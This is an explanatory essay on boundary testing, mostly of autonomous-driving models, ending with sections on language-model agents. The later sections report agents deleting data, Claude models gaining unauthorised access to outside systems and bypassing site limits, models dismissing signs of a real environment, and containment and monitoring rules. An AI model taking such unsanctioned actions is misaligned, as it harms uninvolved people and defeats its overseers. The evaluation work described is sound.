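Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a "Driver Licensing Test" that includes several of these steps. When another car cuts in, for example, they calculate the least braking that would avoid a collision and compare it with how hard people braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if it needs harder braking than 99% of those drivers used. They place more test cases in the high-risk region and run each case three times. A collision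 in any run counts as a failure. In simulation, an open-source driving system failed at least six of the 14 scenarios.

The test labels cases infeasible and leaves them out if they need harder braking than the recorded drivers ever used. That limit depends on the drivers as well as the car. If nobody in the recordings had braked harder than 5 m/s², the test would skip every case that needs between 5 and 8 m/s², although the car could avoid a crash in all of them. Three runs of each case are also too few to draw a curve, because a system that fails a case one time in five has a 51% chance of passing all three.

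Evaluators need ordinary tests as well as tests near the boundary. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Where to put 200 trials

In the earlier track test, the car hits the foam obstacle half the time when it brakes at 14 m, and the chance of a hit falls from about 95% at 11 m to 5% at 17 m. An evaluator who doesn't know these numbers has 200 trials to find them.

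An evaluator could space the trials evenly, with one every 0.2 m up to 40 m. Only about 30 of them would fall between 11 and 17 m, but these would supply 90% of the information about where the boundary lies.

An adaptive plan starts with 20 trials, one every 2 m, which locate the boundary with a standard error of about 1.4 m. The evaluator runs the other 180 trials in batches at the two distances where the latest estimated hit rates are 82% and 18%. Using two distances also shows how gradually the risk changes, which trials at a single distance cannot. If the first estimate is 1.4 m off, the next batch still locates the boundary about as well, because one of its two distances is almost on the boundary.

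| Plan | Standard error of the boundary | Standard error of the spread s | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trials spread evenly | 0.45 m | 0.25 m | 70 |
| 20 spread evenly, 180 placed adaptively | 0.19 m | 0.13 m | 97 |
| All 200 at exactly 14 m | 0.14 m | Cannot be estimated | 100 |

The last plan is only a benchmark, since it requires knowing the answer in advance. The even plan would need about 1,060 trials and 370 hits to locate the boundary as precisely as the adaptive plan does.

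The adaptive plan assumes there is only one boundary. Suppose a policy's radar briefly loses objects between 30.5 and 31.5 m, so the policy also crashes when an obstacle first appears there. The even plan has five trials in that range, but the adaptive plan's first 20 trials miss it and the rest are elsewhere. It is therefore worth running some of the later trials far from the estimated boundary.

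Adaptive placement matters more when several factors vary, since a grid of four factors with ten values each needs 10,000 runs. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next run. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports that the method found clusters of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid. That search looks for the worst violations. To map the boundary, the program should instead choose cases that the statistical model predicts are about equally likely to fail or succeed.

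*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) reviews several searches of this second kind. One uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate their own uncertainty, to find the boundary between crashes and safe outcomes. The review criticises this method for ignoring near-crashes. Recording how close each run came to a collision would help by distinguishing a 10 cm miss from a 10 m miss.

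### Pairs of scenes that differ by one object

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of this kind for current driving models. They took 4,273 recorded scenes in which a car was travelling at 5 to 40 km/h and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stationary car into separate copies of each scene. Each object blocked the point that the car's front bumper reached 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later in the original recording. They drew the object into the recent frames from the relevant cameras, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

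Each model planned a path from the original scene and another from the edited one. Theodoridis and colleagues scored both plans against the inserted object, although the model had not seen it when making the first plan. The effect of seeing the object is then

effect = (share of safe plans with the object visible) − (share of safe plans with the object hidden).

The first plan shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object, and some of these plans avoid it by luck. For example, Alpamayo 2, a driving model from NVIDIA, avoided a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead in 52% of the scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. But the plans it made without seeing the pedestrian also avoided the pedestrian's position 43% of the time, mostly while leaving the road or hitting something else. Its reaction to the pedestrian therefore accounted for only 9 points. (Alpamayo 2 normally receives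 different camera views, which may explain the erratic plans.)

The study tested six models. Four, including Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, are built on models that process images and text, and the other two are built on models that generate video. The table shows the share of unsafe plans when the pedestrian was standing still. The Alpamayo results come from scenes in NVIDIA's own dataset, which suits those models better, and the other results come from NAVSIM.

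| Time until contact | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 s | 94.9% | 99.3% | At least 99.8% |
| 1.5 s | 78.2% | 91.2% | At least 99.4% |
| 2.0 s | 62.0% | 81.9% | At least 97.7% |

The 62% was the best result for any model and object. When the other four models hit the object, they were moving on average less than 2 km/h slower than if they had not seen it. In 35% of the crossing-pedestrian tests, the two plans made by one of these models, AutoVLA, differed by less than 5 cm on average.

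Most of these collisions were easy to avoid. A car travelling at a steady 40 km/h can stop for an obstacle two seconds ahead by braking at 2.8 m/s², no harder than the careful drivers in the earlier example. The models were failing well short of the failure boundary. In the half-second cases, even braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented 22% of the collisions in NAVSIM and 28% in NVIDIA's dataset, so those cases lay beyond the boundary. Excluding them barely changed the results.

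A standard object detector found 99.3% of the objects in the front camera's images, which makes it less likely that the models ignored them because they looked artificial. Theodoridis and colleagues also used 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead, and changed only the speed and past motion reported to the model. The three models that could be tested this way made almost no safe plans when contact was 1.5 seconds away or less.

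### Noticing a hazard and driving on

The two Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan a path. When a pedestrian was inserted, the models usually mentioned the pedestrian in the explanation and wrote that the car should slow down or stop. In most cases, the path they then planned did not slow the car enough.

To test how much the explanation mattered, the researchers replaced it with an instruction to stop immediately. With two seconds until contact, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. Alpamayo 2's share changed by at most 2.6 points. For pedestrians, the main weakness seems to be the link between the explanation and the planned path. The weakness was different for inserted cars, which Alpamayo 1.5 described as stationary in only 33% of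 cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often planned to keep its distance, as if the car were moving.

For two of the other models, ReCogDrive and SimWAM, published versions were available from each stage of training. The table shows how much seeing the object raised the share of safe plans, in percentage points, at speeds below 20 km/h with two seconds until contact.

| Model and training stage | Ordinary driving score | Gain, stationary car | Gain, standing pedestrian |
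|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language model trained on driving | 84.1 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitating human drivers | 86.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| SimWAM, after imitating human drivers | 90.3 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Each stage improved ordinary driving and weakened the reaction to hazards. An evaluator who looked only at the ordinary-driving score would have picked the version that reacted least. Part of ReCogDrive's first drop may be due to a change, made in the same stage, to the component that outputs the path.

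### Teaching a model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to teach ReCogDrive to stop, starting from the version trained by imitation. They doubted that reinforcement learning would work, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. They sampled 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes and found that the training signal would have favoured a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

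They instead calculated the right response, a plan that followed the recorded path but slowed at a constant rate to stop 1 m before the object, with braking capped at 8 m/s². A third of the training examples were hazardous scenes with these plans as targets. Another third showed the same kinds of object placed harmlessly beside the path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. The rest were unedited scenes. Training took 276 steps and changed only the component that outputs the path.

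| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans from seeing the object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Same, with animals, which the training scenes lacked | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans behind real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The small loss in ordinary driving came mainly from slightly slower progress. On the original scenes, the retrained model's planned distance fell by 20% or more in only 0.9% of cases. Those scenes had no inserted objects, so a stricter check for false alarms would add pedestrians standing safely at the roadside.

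The 54.2% score shows why a curve is better than an average. It combines results from four times to contact. In the half-second cases, which make up a quarter of the test, the stated speed was at least 36 km/h, so stopping in time would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s². No realistic braking could have prevented those collisions, so a model that braked perfectly without steering would have scored about 75%.

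ReCogDrive probably already detected that its path was blocked and mainly lacked the response, because so little training was enough and the part of the model that interprets images stayed fixed. This fits the view that careful driving data teaches a model to recognise obstacles better than it teaches emergency braking. The result doesn't show that the model learned where the failure boundary is, because the targets assume a road that allows braking at 8 m/s² and the scoring assumes the car can follow each planned path.

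The benchmark also scores single plans without feedback. A real car replans many times on the way to an obstacle, so a weak first reaction might grow stronger, or it might stay too weak until the car can no longer stop. The other road users follow their recorded motion and never respond to the car. The main tests cover only three types of object and one kind of hazard, an obstacle close ahead.

### Starting an agent in the middle of a failing task

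The same approach works for language-model agents. An evaluator can save the transcript and the computer's state from just before or just after a mistake, then start many runs from that point. Agents make far more errors right after an earlier error than after a correct step, so tests that always start at the beginning of a task will miss much of this behaviour.

For the agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment, the evaluator could start runs ten steps, five steps and one step before the deletion. This would show roughly how close to the deletion a run can start with the agent still avoiding it. Each run would have a matched version that differs only in having a backup. If the agent deletes the directory in 32% of runs with a backup and 30% without one, the backup makes almost no difference. If the figures are 32% and 2%, the agent is probably checking for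 a backup. To test recovery, the evaluator would start other runs just after the deletion, while the files can still be restored.

Developers already use some tests of this kind. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These were "prefill" tests, which generally means the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's output. Such figures can be used to compare models, but they don't estimate how often either one destroys data in ordinary use. A transcript written by someone else may also read oddly to the agent, so it is better to start from mistakes the same agent made in earlier runs.

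### Keeping live tests contained

A disposable copy of a computer makes an agent's mistakes harmless only if the agent can't reach anything outside the copy. Several evaluations in 2026 did not meet this condition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as serious.

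In another case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of milder problems: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports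 in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Some of the harm from live testing therefore falls on people who never agreed to take part. But if evaluators cut off the agent's access to real websites, they learn less about how it behaves there, because an imitation website may not respond as a real one would.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the evaluator confirms this before every evaluation. The evaluator first has the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. The evaluator also checks that the task can be solved, because agents often look for a way around an impossible one. During the test, a monitor watches the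 model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

Under the rules, prompts should also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access. If such a claim turns out to be false, the model has a reason to think the real systems it finds are part of the simulation.

### How boundary tests can mislead

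A search for failures can produce cases that would never happen, and edited scenes can be odd even when they are physically possible. For example, if a pedestrian is edited into a recording, the other drivers carry on as if the road were clear, when they would normally slow down or swerve. Repeating some tests with real hazards, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with stationary vehicles, shows whether the oddness affects the result.

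A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. People usually worry that it will behave better than in real use and make the results too favourable, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that it can also behave worse. Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that the models may have explained away signs that they had reached the real internet, and so kept believing that their targets were simulated. A model that takes risks because it thinks nothing is real will look more dangerous in a test than in ordinary work, and will be most dangerous when it mistakes ordinary work for a test. An evaluator can measure the effect by running the same case with and without obvious signs of a test.

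Retraining changes where a system starts to fail, so old tests may no longer be near the limit. Suppose a policy crashes when an obstacle appears less than 30 m ahead, and retraining lowers that limit to 20 m. If the evaluator reuses trials concentrated between 28 and 32 m, the new policy will pass them all, although it still crashes between 14 and 20 m, where a better response could prevent most of the collisions. The evaluator therefore has to search for the limit again after each retraining. The old cases are still worth running because retraining can bring back failures that an earlier version had overcome. However, developers should not train on these cases, because a pass might then show only that the policy has learned those particular cases.
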